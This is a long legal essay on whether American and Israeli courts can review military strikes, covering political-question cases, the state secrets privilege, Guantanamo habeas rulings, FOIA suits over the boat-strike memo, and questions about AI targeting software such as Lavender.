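Lawyers for a Yemeni family tried to use the passport case against El-Shifa. Judge Brown (2017), in *Ahmed Salem Bin Ali Jaber v. United States*, gives the family's account. In August 2012, they gathered in the village of Khashamir for a wedding. Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam, preached a sermon challenging al-Qaeda to justify its attacks on civilians. Five days later, three young strangers came looking for him. He was afraid of them, so he took along Waleed, a relative and one of the village's two policemen. Salem and Waleed were sitting under a palm tree with two of the strangers when four missiles killed all five men.

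The family believed this was a "signature strike", in which the United States attacks unidentified people because data show them communicating and moving like militants. They said the drone's operators could have fired earlier, when the strangers were alone on the road, or had them arrested at a checkpoint. An allied Yemeni base was about three kilometers away. A Yemeni security official later offered a relative $100,000 in American dollars and said it came from the United States, but withdrew that statement when the family asked for it in writing.

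The family asked the court to declare the strike unlawful and did not seek damages. Brown, writing for a unanimous panel, found it hard to imagine a precedent more directly against them than El-Shifa. They alleged that no urgent military purpose had justified the strike and that the risk to civilians had been excessive, and she treated both claims as challenges to the wisdom of an attack. The passport case did not help them, because there the court had only to interpret a statute and test it against the Constitution. The family also pointed to the rules for drone strikes that the Bush and Obama administrations had written for themselves. Brown replied that publishing such rules does not authorise judges to enforce them.

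A post on Lawfare, a national security law site, questioned whether the judges had done all they could. One of the statutes the family relied on, the Torture Victim Protection Act, exempts killings that are lawful under international law. The argument has some force, because Congress had at least told judges which body of law to apply. The suit would still have failed, because the act does not cover American officials.

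Brown then wrote a second opinion expressing her dissatisfaction with the first. She thought El-Shifa made sense for a single response to a rare threat but was "a wholly inadequate response" to a standard procedure that the executive would repeat hundreds or thousands of times. She suspected that technology had made the doctrines that keep such cases out of court largely obsolete, but judges bound by precedent could not replace them. She also saw "pitifully little oversight" within the executive, whose review boards worked in secret and often seemed keener to excuse agencies than to hold them to account. She called oversight by Congress "a joke" because its committees were too big and leaked.

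Her distinction between a single strike and a procedure remains useful. The government counted 473 counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones over seven years under President Obama, and in 2026 Maven contributed to more strikes than that in a day. The American Society of International Law records that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2017. The family also sued in Germany, where a court heard their case.

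### Claims that judges have been willing to hear

Courts elsewhere have not always followed those in Washington. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the case about the Iranian airliner, an appeals court in California held that judges could hear the families' suit. According to Just Security, the court stressed that the families wanted only money, which interferes less with the executive than an order or a declaration does. The United States' admission of its mistake probably helped. The families still lost because of sovereign immunity.

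Koohi and El-Shifa put claimants in an awkward position. Immunity leads them to drop damages claims and seek a declaration instead, as Idris did, but judges are especially wary of declaring that the president was wrong.

The most useful contrast is between two cases about fishermen. In *Wu Tien Li-Shou v. United States* (2015), pirates had hijacked a fishing boat and were holding its master hostage. An American warship on a NATO anti-piracy mission fired on the boat, killing the master, and then sank it. His widow sued for negligence under the same maritime laws that the families in *Burnley* rely on. The appeals court in Virginia refused to hear the case. The judges wrote that they "do not know the waters," and that hearing it would have required them to examine what warnings the sailors gave, which ammunition they chose and how quickly they increased their fire.

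The government cited that case when four Jamaican fishermen sued the Coast Guard. According to the account in *Weir v. United States* (2021), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a storm disabled their engine in September 2017 and they drifted toward Haiti. Officers who suspected them of smuggling marijuana searched the boat for hours, found none, set the boat on fire and sank it. For 32 days the Coast Guard moved the men from ship to ship, mostly chained to the open deck, including during a hurricane. Their families thought they were dead and began selling their belongings.

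Judge Thomas Hogan let the men sue over the way the Coast Guard had treated them and over the loss of their boat. The officers had been enforcing an American drug law, and judges know how to assess the care of prisoners at sea. He rejected two claims about the failure to notify the men's families, because they would have drawn him into diplomacy with Jamaica. He also declined to say whether the United States should have brought the men ashore before Jamaica agreed to their prosecution. The case reportedly ended in a financial settlement, according to Just Security.

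Hogan also had to distinguish *Bancoult v. McNamara* (2006), about islanders whom the United States removed from the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean to make room for a military base. They too complained of their treatment aboard ship, including six days without food, and the appeals court in Washington refused to hear their claims. The conditions aboard ship were equally easy for a judge to understand in both cases. The difference was that the islanders' treatment was part of a plan for a military base, while the Jamaicans' was part of a drug investigation.

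A court may give less weight to the military setting when the defendant is a private company. In *Al-Shimari v. CACI* (2016), Iraqis sued the company, saying that contractors had tortured them at Abu Ghraib prison. The same appeals court that had turned away the fisherman's widow held that judges can hear claims over contractors' unlawful acts even if the military was in control. Brown thought this was backwards, because a judge would have to decide whether an act was unlawful to find out whether the court could hear the claim. Her criticism is fair, but the ruling is of some interest now that companies supply the software that finds targets.

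### "Armed conflict" and "invasion"

If courts can review law enforcement but mostly not warfare, a lot depends on who decides which category an operation falls into. On the government's account, the boats in the Caribbean and Pacific strikes were smuggling drugs, which is what the Coast Guard suspected the Jamaicans in *Weir* of doing. If the Navy had chained the crews to a deck, the crews could have cited *Weir*. Because the government says it is at war with the cartels and blows the boats up, the crews' relatives face *Wu Tien Li-Shou* and *El-Shifa* instead. If *Burnley* reaches the question of whether an armed conflict exists, the government will probably argue that this is itself a political question.

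The best recent evidence on how far judges will test such a label comes from the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets the president detain and deport citizens of a hostile country without the usual immigration procedures. The president can use it only if Congress has declared war or a foreign nation or government is carrying out, attempting or threatening an "invasion or predatory incursion". Before 2025, presidents had used the act in three wars, all declared, according to WBHM's *Trump cannot use Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelan gang members*.

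On March 14, 2025, President Trump proclaimed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States in league with Venezuela's government. The proclamation made alleged members aged 14 or older subject to immediate removal. The next day, the government flew a large group of them toward a prison in El Salvador and did not turn the planes around when a judge in Washington ordered a halt.

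On April 7, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that detainees had to file individual habeas petitions in the districts where the government held them, which ended the nationwide case in Washington. But all nine justices agreed that the detainees were entitled to judicial review, and the court required the government to give them notice in time to seek it. Twelve days later, the court stopped the government from deporting a group of men in northern Texas who had not had a proper chance to object.

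The justices did not say whether there was an invasion. They left this to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, where two of three judges wrote on September 2, 2025, "we find no invasion or predatory incursion". *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals* (Kudrin and Thomas, 2025) reports that the majority found the act's conditions were not met even on the government's own account of the facts. In the majority's view, an invasion requires some military action, and smuggling and illegal migration are not military action. The majority treated the meaning of "invasion" as a question for judges, as the Supreme Court had done with the passport law.

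The full court set this ruling aside after 28 days, on September 30, and agreed to rehear the case. At the hearing in January 2026, the judges seemed split over how much deference they owed the president, according to Eakin (2026), in *5th Circ. Appears Divided On President's Alien Enemies Power*. It then emerged that the government had deported all three named claimants under ordinary immigration law, which the Supreme Court had expressly allowed. On August 13, without deciding what an invasion is, Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *W.M.M. v. Trump*, dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning that no ruling could help the claimants any longer.

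Judge James Ho agreed that the case was moot but argued that courts should have accepted the president's word. His best argument is based on the wording of the act, which mentions invasion in the same sentence as declared war and grants the same powers in either case. Everyone accepts that courts may not ask whether Congress had good reason to declare a war, so Ho thinks they should give the president's finding of an invasion the same deference. He also relied on *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), in which the Supreme Court let President Truman keep deporting Germans three years after Germany's surrender because the justices would not second-guess whether the danger had passed.

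The comparison is weaker than Ho makes it sound. In Ludecke there had been a formal declaration of war, which a judge can look up, but whether something is an invasion depends on what happened. If a president can meet the act's condition just by proclaiming an invasion, the condition does not limit the president.

Vladeck thinks the government avoided the Supreme Court because it expected to lose there, since it had strong reason to hurry while the courts were blocking its removals. Ho's opinion complicates this a little, because it shows the government was asking the full Fifth Circuit to rule for it on the law. But a party worried about the justices would also sensibly have tried to win there first. In any case, no binding decision holds the proclamation unlawful, and as far as is publicly known, nobody has been deported under the act since March 15, 2025.

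The label came up again when Trump signed a narrower order on birthright citizenship, after the Supreme Court struck down his first in June 2026. The new order covered, among others, the children of "alien enemies", by which he meant members of groups such as designated cartels. CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump's latest effort to narrow birthright citizenship* (2026) reports that Judge Deborah Boardman blocked it in September. She relied on the June ruling and did not examine the exceptions in detail, so she had little need to consider who counts as an enemy.

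Judges have therefore been willing to test the label "armed conflict" only when a person in American custody asks what a word in a statute means. The relatives of people killed at sea are not in custody, and the statute they rely on does not mention armed conflict. They do have a statute, though, and "armed conflict" is a term of international law with recognised criteria. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court rejected President Bush's view of which law governed the conflict with al-Qaeda, although the claimant in that case was also a prisoner.

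### Should judges stay out?

The argument that judges lack the competence to review uses of force is strongest in a case like Wu Tien Li-Shou. A judge with no naval experience would have to decide, years later and under no time pressure, whether sailors had fired too soon at a boat carrying pirates. Experts could help, but officers on both sides would have to testify about tactics, and commanders might start planning operations with lawsuits in mind.

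One argument for courts staying out is that a country should speak with one voice abroad. If a president tells allies that a strike was necessary and a court declares it unlawful, other governments do not know whom to believe. American courts now give this argument less weight than they once did. Hogan noted in Weir that, under a 2019 decision, a clash between a judge and another branch is not enough to keep a court from deciding a case if neither of the first two Baker features is present.

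Griffith supports the democratic argument by quoting *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973), a case about the training of Ohio's National Guard, in which the Supreme Court said that responsibility for military decisions properly belongs to branches "periodically subject to electoral accountability". He also argues that judges who review strikes with great deference will uphold nearly all of them, and the executive can then present a political choice as one that a neutral court has approved.

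The reply is that judges who enforce a statute or a constitutional right are not making military policy. Kavanaugh lists *Little v. Barreme* (1804) among the wartime cases the Supreme Court has decided. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress had authorised the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports. The president's instructions extended this to ships coming from those ports, and a navy captain who seized one had to pay damages. The justices had only to compare an order with a law, which required no knowledge of naval tactics. Enforcing the law was also democratic, since elected legislators had written it.

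I would not say the reply wins outright, and neither side is helped by pretending that law and wisdom separate cleanly.

Many of the laws that protect civilians cannot be applied without military judgment. The ban on attacks that cause excessive civilian harm is as binding as any statute, but applying it requires weighing that harm against the military advantage. The bin Ali Jaber family invoked that ban, but Brown treated their claim as a complaint that the strike was unwise.

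The reply is therefore convincing for rules that officials either followed or did not, but much less so for rules about how well they judged. If a statute required the Pentagon to test targeting software before using it and officers skipped the test, a court could treat the claim much as the justices treated the passport law, provided that Congress had also given somebody the right to sue. If the claim was instead that the software had passed its test but still made too many errors for use in a crowded city, a court that follows El-Shifa would probably see it as a question about the wisdom of the attack.

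The table sorts the main cases by what the claimants asked a court to decide.

| What the court had to decide | Case | Did judges hear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a strike on a foreign target was a mistake | El-Shifa (2010) | No |
| Whether a drone strike was unnecessary or excessive | bin Ali Jaber (2017) | No |
| Whether sailors used force carelessly on a NATO mission | Wu Tien Li-Shou (2015) | No |
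| Whether the military mistreated people it moved to build a base | Bancoult (2006) | No |
| Whether to pay damages for an airliner shot down by mistake | Koohi (1992) | Fit for a court, but immunity barred the claim |
| Whether officials may kill a particular American abroad | The two Al-Aulaqi cases (2010, 2014) | No before the strike; afterwards fit for a court, but with no remedy |
| Whether contractors unlawfully abused prisoners | Al-Shimari (2016) | Yes, if the acts were unlawful when committed |
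| Whether the Coast Guard mistreated drug suspects | Weir (2021) | Yes |
| Whether the Coast Guard should have acted before Jamaica consented | Weir (2021) | No |
| Whether officials must obey a statute on passports | Zivotofsky (2012) | Yes, but the statute fell in 2015 |
| Whether a gang's activities are an "invasion" under a statute | W.M.M. (2025–26) | Yes, but the full court set the ruling aside and the case became moot |

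## What can a court do when the evidence is secret?

A judge who agrees to hear a case over a strike still has to find out what happened, but most of the records are classified. The government can refuse to produce them by invoking the state secrets privilege, which judges developed case by case. It did so against Bilal Abdul Kareem, the journalist in Syria.

### How the privilege works

The leading case arose from the crash of a B-29 bomber on October 6, 1948. An engine caught fire while the plane was testing secret electronic equipment over Georgia, and six of the nine crew and three of the four civilian observers died. The observers' widows sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, but it offered to let them question the three surviving crewmen about anything unclassified. The trial judge ordered the government to produce the report so that he could check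 whether it contained secrets. When the government declined, he treated its negligence as proven and awarded damages.

U.S. courts still follow the procedure the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force plane crash sought the accident report. The head of the department that holds the information must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military matters that ought to stay secret. The more the party seeking the evidence needs it, the more closely the judge examines the government's claim. The Court reversed a judgment for the widows, reasoning that their need was weak because they could have questioned the surviving crew. But once a judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, even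 the greatest need cannot overcome the privilege.

The justices wrote that judges must not leave control of the evidence to the "caprice of executive officers", but that a judge already persuaded of the danger should not insist on seeing the document, even alone in chambers. They upheld the claim although no judge had read the accident report. Decades later, the daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report online. She and other relatives argued that it contained nothing about secret equipment and that the government had defrauded the court. The courts refused to reopen the case, according to *The State Secrets Privilege*, a report for Congress by Elsea and Liu (2022). One judge thought the accident report could reasonably have revealed something about the Air Force's engineering. That may be right, but a judge could probably have settled the matter quickly by reading the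 report in 1950.

The widows also pointed out that in a criminal trial, a government that withholds evidence the accused needs may have to let the accused go. The justices answered that this rule applies when the government prosecutes, not when it has only consented to be sued. So when relatives sue over a strike, the government can withhold evidence without penalty, and the relatives must make their case without it.

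### How secrecy ends a whole case

When a claim of privilege is valid, the court excludes the secret evidence. In principle the suit continues with whatever is left, but that is often too little. Elsea and Liu describe a suit that failed because the plaintiffs could not prove, without the secret records, their claim that the National Security Agency had intercepted their messages. Courts may also dismiss a suit because secrecy deprives the government of a defense. When a man claimed that the FBI had rejected him for a job over his father's politics, judges read the FBI's reason in private, found it lawful but secret, and dismissed the suit. A covert CIA officer lost a racial discrimination case because any trial would have centered on how the CIA operates.

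A widow whose husband was killed beside a warehouse in a military strike could lose her lawsuit for any of three reasons. Without the target folder, she cannot show that software mislabeled the building. The officer who approved the strike may have relied on an intercept that the government will not reveal, which would keep the court from hearing the full defense. And a trial about how the software finds targets could reveal American targeting methods.

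Some suits end before anyone asks for evidence. In 1876, the Supreme Court refused to hear a claim for unpaid wages by the estate of a Civil War spy, because the contract itself was secret. In 2011, it applied the same approach to a case about stealth technology and left the government and its contractor "where they stood when they knocked on the courthouse door". A dispute between the Pentagon and a software company over a failed targeting system could end the same way. The public would lose as well as the company, since few others would have both inside knowledge of the system and a reason to prove that it did not work.

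Judges can sometimes black out the sensitive parts of a document and release the rest. Some decline to do this because of the "mosaic theory", which holds that an enemy can uncover a secret by combining harmless-looking facts, and that judges are badly placed to see how. The theory is reasonable. For example, if ten target files each gave the age of the imagery and the software's confidence score, an enemy might work out what the software tends to miss. But the theory has no obvious limit, since almost any fact could help reveal a secret when combined with others.

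### Two decisions in 2022

Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay, was the first al-Qaeda suspect held in the CIA's secret prisons. He wanted two former CIA contractors who had helped devise the agency's interrogation program to testify for Polish prosecutors. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA held him in Poland, and a former Polish president had acknowledged the site. A federal appeals court reasoned that information cannot be a state secret if it is no longer secret.

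In *United States v. Zubaydah*, the Supreme Court held that the government could withhold some information that the press had already reported. Justice Breyer wrote that confirmation by an insider would remove the doubt that press reports leave, and could damage the CIA's relations with foreign services. Justice Kagan would have let the CIA's contractors describe Zubaydah's treatment without naming the country where he was held. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, thought that judges should not be "ignorant as judges of what we know to be true as citizens".

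Under the decision, strike cases depend heavily on whether officials have publicly acknowledged the strike. President Trump announced the strike in *Burnley* himself, so the government can hardly call it a secret, although it can still protect the intelligence behind it. The situation may be different for 17 Ecuadorian fishermen who survived attacks on their boats. According to Truthout's *Trump Admin Kills 6 in Boat Strike*, they have sued over three strikes that the administration has not publicly claimed. News reports will not oblige the government to confirm responsibility for those strikes.

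*FBI v. Fazaga* was about whether Congress had limited the state secrets privilege. The claimants said that the FBI had spied on them unlawfully. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires judges to examine surveillance records in private if the attorney general swears that disclosure would harm national security, and then to decide whether the surveillance was lawful. An appeals court held that this procedure had replaced the privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The act does not mention the privilege, and the justices thought the two procedures addressed different questions, since whether surveillance is lawful does not depend on whether disclosing it would do harm.

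Elsea and Liu of the Congressional Research Service (2023), which advises Congress, found that this reasoning differed from the court's traditional test for when a statute displaces judge-made law. They expect it to extend to other statutes on classified evidence. If they are right, a law that let judges review strikes would have to override the privilege explicitly. Even that might not work, because Congress might be unable to remove the privilege if it comes from the Constitution. Goitein points out in *The State Secrets Sidestep* that the 2022 decisions gave little guidance on whether it does.

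### Ways to let somebody else see the secret

The simplest method is in camera review, in which the judge reads the material alone. In *Protect Democracy Project, Inc. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2018), a suit in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia over documents about the legal basis for missile strikes, the judge read eleven of the documents because the government's descriptions were too vague. Congress has provided for private review in several fields, including sanctions on drug traffickers, the listing of foreign terrorist organisations and the exclusion of risky suppliers from government contracts, but it has passed nothing similar for strikes. In this kind of review the judge hears only the government's side, so nobody can point out, for example, that an informant has a grudge or that another warehouse across town has the same name.

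The claimant's own lawyer can help a court assess secret evidence by obtaining a security clearance, reading the material and arguing about it, as long as the lawyer does not tell the client what it contains. American courts have used cleared lawyers in criminal trials and, on a large scale, in the Guantanamo cases. They have been much less willing to do so when the government invokes the state secrets privilege. Khaled El-Masri, a German, said that the CIA had abducted and abused him after mistaking him for somebody else. He proposed a closed trial with cleared lawyers, but an appeals court refused in 2007 because it read *Reynolds* as ruling this out.

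Britain has used special advocates since 1997, and Canada adopted a similar system in 2008. These are security-cleared lawyers who read the secret evidence and challenge it in a closed hearing on behalf of the person affected. Once advocates have read the evidence, they can generally no longer discuss the case freely with that person. This is a serious handicap, because often only that person knows the innocent explanation. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights held that terrorism suspects detained in Britain must at least be told enough about the allegations to give their advocate useful instructions.

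Unclassified summaries are meant to tell people enough about secret evidence to answer it. A 1980 American law lets prosecutors replace a classified document with a summary if the accused can still defend himself about as well. But a summary can be too vague to answer. Telling a warehouse's neighbors that "imagery indicated a missile store" would not help them much to dispute the claim. If they learned the date of the image, they might remember what stood in the yard that week.

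### What judges did with intelligence at Guantanamo

The best evidence on whether judges can weigh intelligence comes from cases brought by prisoners at Guantanamo Bay. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the prisoners had a constitutional right to challenge their detention before a federal judge. Trial judges in Washington then spent several years reading interrogation reports and other secret files.

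Judge Thomas Hogan wrote common rules for most of the Guantánamo detention cases. The government had to show that its grounds for holding a prisoner were more likely true than not. The prisoner's lawyers could normally see the classified evidence if they had security clearances, and the prisoner was supposed to receive an adequate substitute for it. Judges admitted hearsay, or secondhand statements, and then decided how much weight to give it.

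Judges have been able to assess secret evidence in cases brought by Guantánamo detainees. In November 2008, Judge Richard Leon ordered the release of five of six men whom Bosnia had handed over, because the claim that they had planned to fight in Afghanistan rested on a single unnamed source. He upheld the detention of the sixth, against whom the government had more evidence. In an earlier case under a different procedure, the government argued that an allegation was reliable because it appeared in several documents. The appeals court replied that saying it three times did not make it true. Software that merges many databases can make the same mistake by counting one source several times.

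*No Hearing Habeas* (2012), a study from Seton Hall University's law school, compared the results of Guantánamo prisoners' habeas cases before and after July 2010, when the appeals court in Washington decided *Al-Adahi v. Obama*. Prisoners won 20 of the 34 cases before that decision (59%) and one of the 12 after it (8%).

Mohammed al-Adahi was a Yemeni who had met Osama bin Laden and spent several days at an al-Qaeda training camp. The trial judge found each piece of evidence against him insufficient and ordered his release. The appeals court reversed, holding that she should have considered the evidence together, which is correct as a matter of probability. If two independent facts are each three times as likely for a member of al-Qaeda as for anyone else, the pair is nine times as likely. But if both facts come from the same informant, the second adds almost nothing, and a judge can find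 that out only by examining each piece separately.

A year later, in *Latif v. Obama*, the same court told trial judges to presume that a government intelligence report accurately records what the source said, unless the prisoner can rebut the presumption. Judge Brown wrote the opinion, six years before she complained about weak oversight in the Khashamir case. Judge Tatel objected in dissent that the report was produced in the fog of war, by a process the judges knew almost nothing about. The ruling set aside Adnan Latif's win, the only one among the 12 later cases, and he died at Guantanamo in 2012.

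Chance is a poor explanation for the drop. If the 21 wins had fallen at random among the 46 cases, the probability of one win or none in the last 12 would have been about 1 in 400. Part of the drop may be due to harder cases, because the government had been reviewing its prisoners and sending some home, so the men still in court were probably those against whom it had more evidence. The Seton Hall researchers found that judges had rejected 40% of the government's factual allegations before *Al-Adahi* and 14% afterwards, but either harder cases or the ruling itself would produce that pattern.

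The appeals are better evidence of the effect of deference. Al-Adahi and Latif won their cases, but the appeals court overturned both wins on the same evidence because it had changed how judges should weigh it. By the time of the count, that court had not upheld any contested win. Greater deference therefore explains a good part of the drop, although 12 cases are too few to tell how much. The appeals court may sometimes have been right about the men, but outsiders cannot check because they cannot read the files.

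Judges protected secrets while they heard these cases, which weakens the objection that courts cannot handle intelligence at all. But the second half of the record supports a different objection. In the Sudanese factory case, Judge Griffith warned about deferential judges, and something close to what he feared happened after 2010.

### Freedom-of-information suits

Anyone can request a document from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the agency refuses. The refusal itself is the injury that allows the requester to sue, so he does not have to prove that he is on a target list or that a missile killed his brother. The agency must justify the refusal under one of the act's exemptions, which cover properly classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and internal advice that a legal privilege protects.

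The public learned the legal case for killing Anwar al-Aulaqi, whose father had failed in court, after The New York Times and the ACLU sued for documents. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions generally bind the executive, had approved the killing in a July 2010 memo. A trial judge ruled for the government in January 2013, with evident regret. In April 2014, an appeals court in New York reversed that ruling because officials had publicly defended the killing and the government had released a paper with much the same reasoning as the memo.

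The administration was also under political pressure to disclose the memo. President Obama had nominated its author, David Barron, as a judge, and according to TPM's *Why This Trump Lame-Duck Judicial Nomination Could be a Self-Own*, senators used the nomination to obtain the memo on the eve of the vote. The public got it that June, almost three years after al-Aulaqi's death, when the appeals court published a version with the intelligence about him blacked out.

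The current dispute is over the memo that the same office wrote on the boat strikes. According to Judge Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order* (2026), the campaign began with a directive from President Trump in July 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth followed in August with an order that reportedly let the military attack without positively identifying anyone on board, and the first strike came on September 2. The memo is dated September 5. It reportedly also promises the people who carry out the strikes protection from prosecution, according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. Members of Congress have been able to read the memo, but the public has not.

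The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights sued for the memo in December 2025. In its brief, the ACLU (2026) argued that the memo could not be confidential advice on a decision because the decision had already been made. It also argued that the Pentagon had adopted the memo as its "working law", the law an agency applies in practice and may not keep secret. The U.S. government (2026) replied that the whole memo was privileged advice for the president and senior officials on possible military action, and that parts of it also contained classified facts and intelligence sources.

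On September 30, 2026, Engelmayer found that the memo was working law, so the government lost two of its privileges, those for internal deliberation and for a lawyer's advice to a client. He relied heavily on officials' own words. Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo on 'Cold-Blooded Murder'* quotes him as writing that they had repeatedly embraced the memo, "and it only", as setting the legal limits of the strikes.

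A third privilege protects confidential communications with the president, and Engelmayer held that it had covered the memo when the office wrote it. But the government can lose this privilege by passing a document beyond the president's close advisers for other purposes, for example to instruct the armed forces. The Pentagon's general counsel had sworn only that a limited group of senior officials and their lawyers had read the memo there, and the judge said this statement raised more questions than it answered. He ordered the government to give him the memo and a sworn list of everyone who had seen it, with dates and reasons.

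The government gave Judge Engelmayer the memo but asked him to withdraw his demand for a list of who had read it. It argued that the president can never lose the privilege because a memo circulates within the executive branch, and that even a private submission about who had read the memo would violate the separation of powers. On October 27, Engelmayer called both arguments "baseless" and noted that the government could win the case by showing that its statements about access were true. The government filed a new sworn statement and another brief on November 10, then sent him a letter on November 18 after a further order. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* reported that he was still considering the presidential privilege in early December. The Justice Department has claimed the same privilege for its memo on the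 jet that Qatar gave the president.

The two halves of the government's case are hard to reconcile. If hardly anyone outside the president's circle has read the memo, then almost nobody in the armed forces has seen the text that has governed a campaign that had killed a reported 249 people by the end of November. Secrecy also looks less necessary when the administration can drop it at will. Just Security noted that the administration released its memo on the attack on Venezuela almost at once.

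Even if the requesters won completely, they would get the government's legal theory but not the evidence for any strike. The New York Times is suing separately for the full videos of the boat strikes, which would bring it closer to that evidence. It argues that the Pentagon cannot plausibly withhold the videos after posting clips on social media (DeMuth, 2026, *NY Times Says Gov't Can't Justify Concealing Boat Strike Videos*). The Pentagon responds that the full recordings contain classified details that the clips do not (Berg, 2026, *DOD Says Boat Strike Videos Sought By NYT Are Classified*). It would give the same answer to a request for the target folder on a warehouse, and the requester would have no published clips to cite.

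## Do courts outside the United States review military force more readily?

Judges in several other democracies have gone further than American judges in reviewing military force. Israel's Supreme Court went furthest, setting legal conditions for killing suspected militants while the army was still carrying out such killings.

### Israel's targeted killings judgment

During the second Palestinian uprising, which started in 2000, Israeli forces began killing members of armed groups in the West Bank and Gaza whom they held responsible for attacks. Two human rights organisations, one Israeli and one Palestinian, petitioned against the policy. By their count, the strikes had killed close to 300 members of armed groups and about 150 nearby civilians by the end of 2005. An American court would probably have dismissed the case at once for lack of standing, because the organisations did not claim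 to be on a target list, but Israel's Supreme Court lets groups petition it directly on matters of public importance.

In *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel* (2006), the Supreme Court of Israel ruled on the government's policy of targeted killing. The government argued that the subject was not justiciable, meaning not suitable for a court to decide, and the court had accepted much the same argument in 2002. This time Aharon Barak, who had just retired as the court's president, rejected it for four reasons. The policy affected human rights. The dispute was about the content of international law, which is a legal matter. International courts already decide such questions, and he saw no reason why national courts could not. Finally, the law requires an objective examination after an army kills innocent civilians, and judges can help keep that examination objective.

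The petitioners also had a legal advantage over American claimants. Customary international law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation, is automatically part of Israeli law unless a statute contradicts it. The petitioners therefore did not need a law like the Death on the High Seas Act to give them a right to sue.

Barak then had to separate law from military judgment, the same problem that Judge Griffith faced over the Sudanese factory. The Supreme Court of Israel said that how closely judges review a decision depends on the question. Judges decide for themselves what the law of armed conflict permits. When a commander decides on professional grounds to carry out a particular strike, judges ask only whether a reasonable commander could have made that decision. Most disputes fall between the two, and judges review them more closely the more they depend on law. Griffith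 had treated whether a strike was justified as entirely a question of wisdom, so in his court almost no disputes fall in between.

On the law, the court held that members of armed groups are civilians, and that civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. People who plan attacks or send others to carry them out take a direct part. So does a man who drives ammunition to the place where fighters will use it, but a man who sells them food does not. Somebody who fought once and then left is protected again, while somebody who has made an armed group his "home" stays a target between attacks. The court left the cases in between for individual decision, under four conditions:

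1. The army needs well-founded information about who the person is and what he does. It bears a heavy burden of proof and must verify carefully if there is doubt.
2. The army may not attack if it can use a less harmful means. It should arrest and try a suspect where it can do so without too much risk to soldiers or bystanders.
3. After the attack, there must be a thorough and independent investigation of whether the army identified the right person and of the circumstances. The state should compensate innocent victims in appropriate cases.
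4. Harm to bystanders must be proportionate to the military advantage. Soldiers may shoot a sniper on his porch even if a passerby might be hurt, but they may not bomb the building from the air and hit scores of residents.

The two legal systems treat the second condition very differently. Judge Brown treated the bin Ali Jaber family's point about a possible arrest as a complaint about the wisdom of the attack. Under the Israeli judgment, the same point would be an allegation that the army had broken the law.

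The first condition matters most for software. The law allows the army to attack the ammunition driver but not the food seller. Both may phone the same fighters and visit the same houses, so a program that scores people by their contacts could easily confuse them.

Under the judges' approach, a committee first investigates a strike, and the court can then review the committee's decision in appropriate cases. This division of labor is sensible because the committee can employ people who understand targeting. But the court's contribution depends on a committee existing and doing work worth reviewing.

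HaMoked's *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. The Government of Israel* (2006), a human rights group's record of the case, lists the petition as rejected. The court rejected it because the legality of each strike depends on its facts, so the court would not declare targeted killing always lawful or always unlawful.

### What became of the examination duty

The best-known examination was of a strike in July 2002, before the judgment, when an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on a house in Gaza where Salah Shehadeh, the head of Hamas's military wing, was staying. It killed Shehadeh, an aide and 13 civilians, many of them children. Campaigners went to court to demand a criminal investigation, and after the 2006 judgment the government agreed to set up an independent commission instead. In 2011, almost nine years after the strike, the commission reported that the harm to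 civilians had been disproportionate, blamed faulty intelligence and found no grounds to prosecute anybody. A retired Supreme Court judge chaired it, but the prime minister had appointed the commission and its other members came from the security services, so it does badly on the test of appointment.

The army built a standing system to examine strikes in later wars. Since 2014, teams of officers from outside the chain of command that ordered a strike have collected the facts for the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The government points out that the attorney general and the Supreme Court can review those decisions. Critics reply that the chief lawyer's office also advises commanders on targeting policy, so it may be investigating conduct that its own lawyers approved. That seems a serious objection to calling the examination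 independent in the sense the court meant.

Israel's Supreme Court has continued to hear and dismiss petitions about the use of force. In 2018, human rights groups challenged the rules under which soldiers fired at protesters along the Gaza fence. The court ruled unanimously for the army within weeks. In March 2025, after about a year of hearings and government updates, it unanimously dismissed a petition over humanitarian aid to Gaza.

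No publicly known petition has asked the court to review a target generated by AI in Gaza, although published allegations would give it something to examine. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

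If the magazine was right, a petitioner could ask the court whether a 20-second check meets its requirement that information be thoroughly verified. This question concerns the army's method and is close to the legal end of Barak's scale, and judges could answer it without reconsidering any particular strike. They would still need to know what the officers saw in those 20 seconds, and the army would probably offer to show them that only in private.

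### Germany and the relay station at Ramstein

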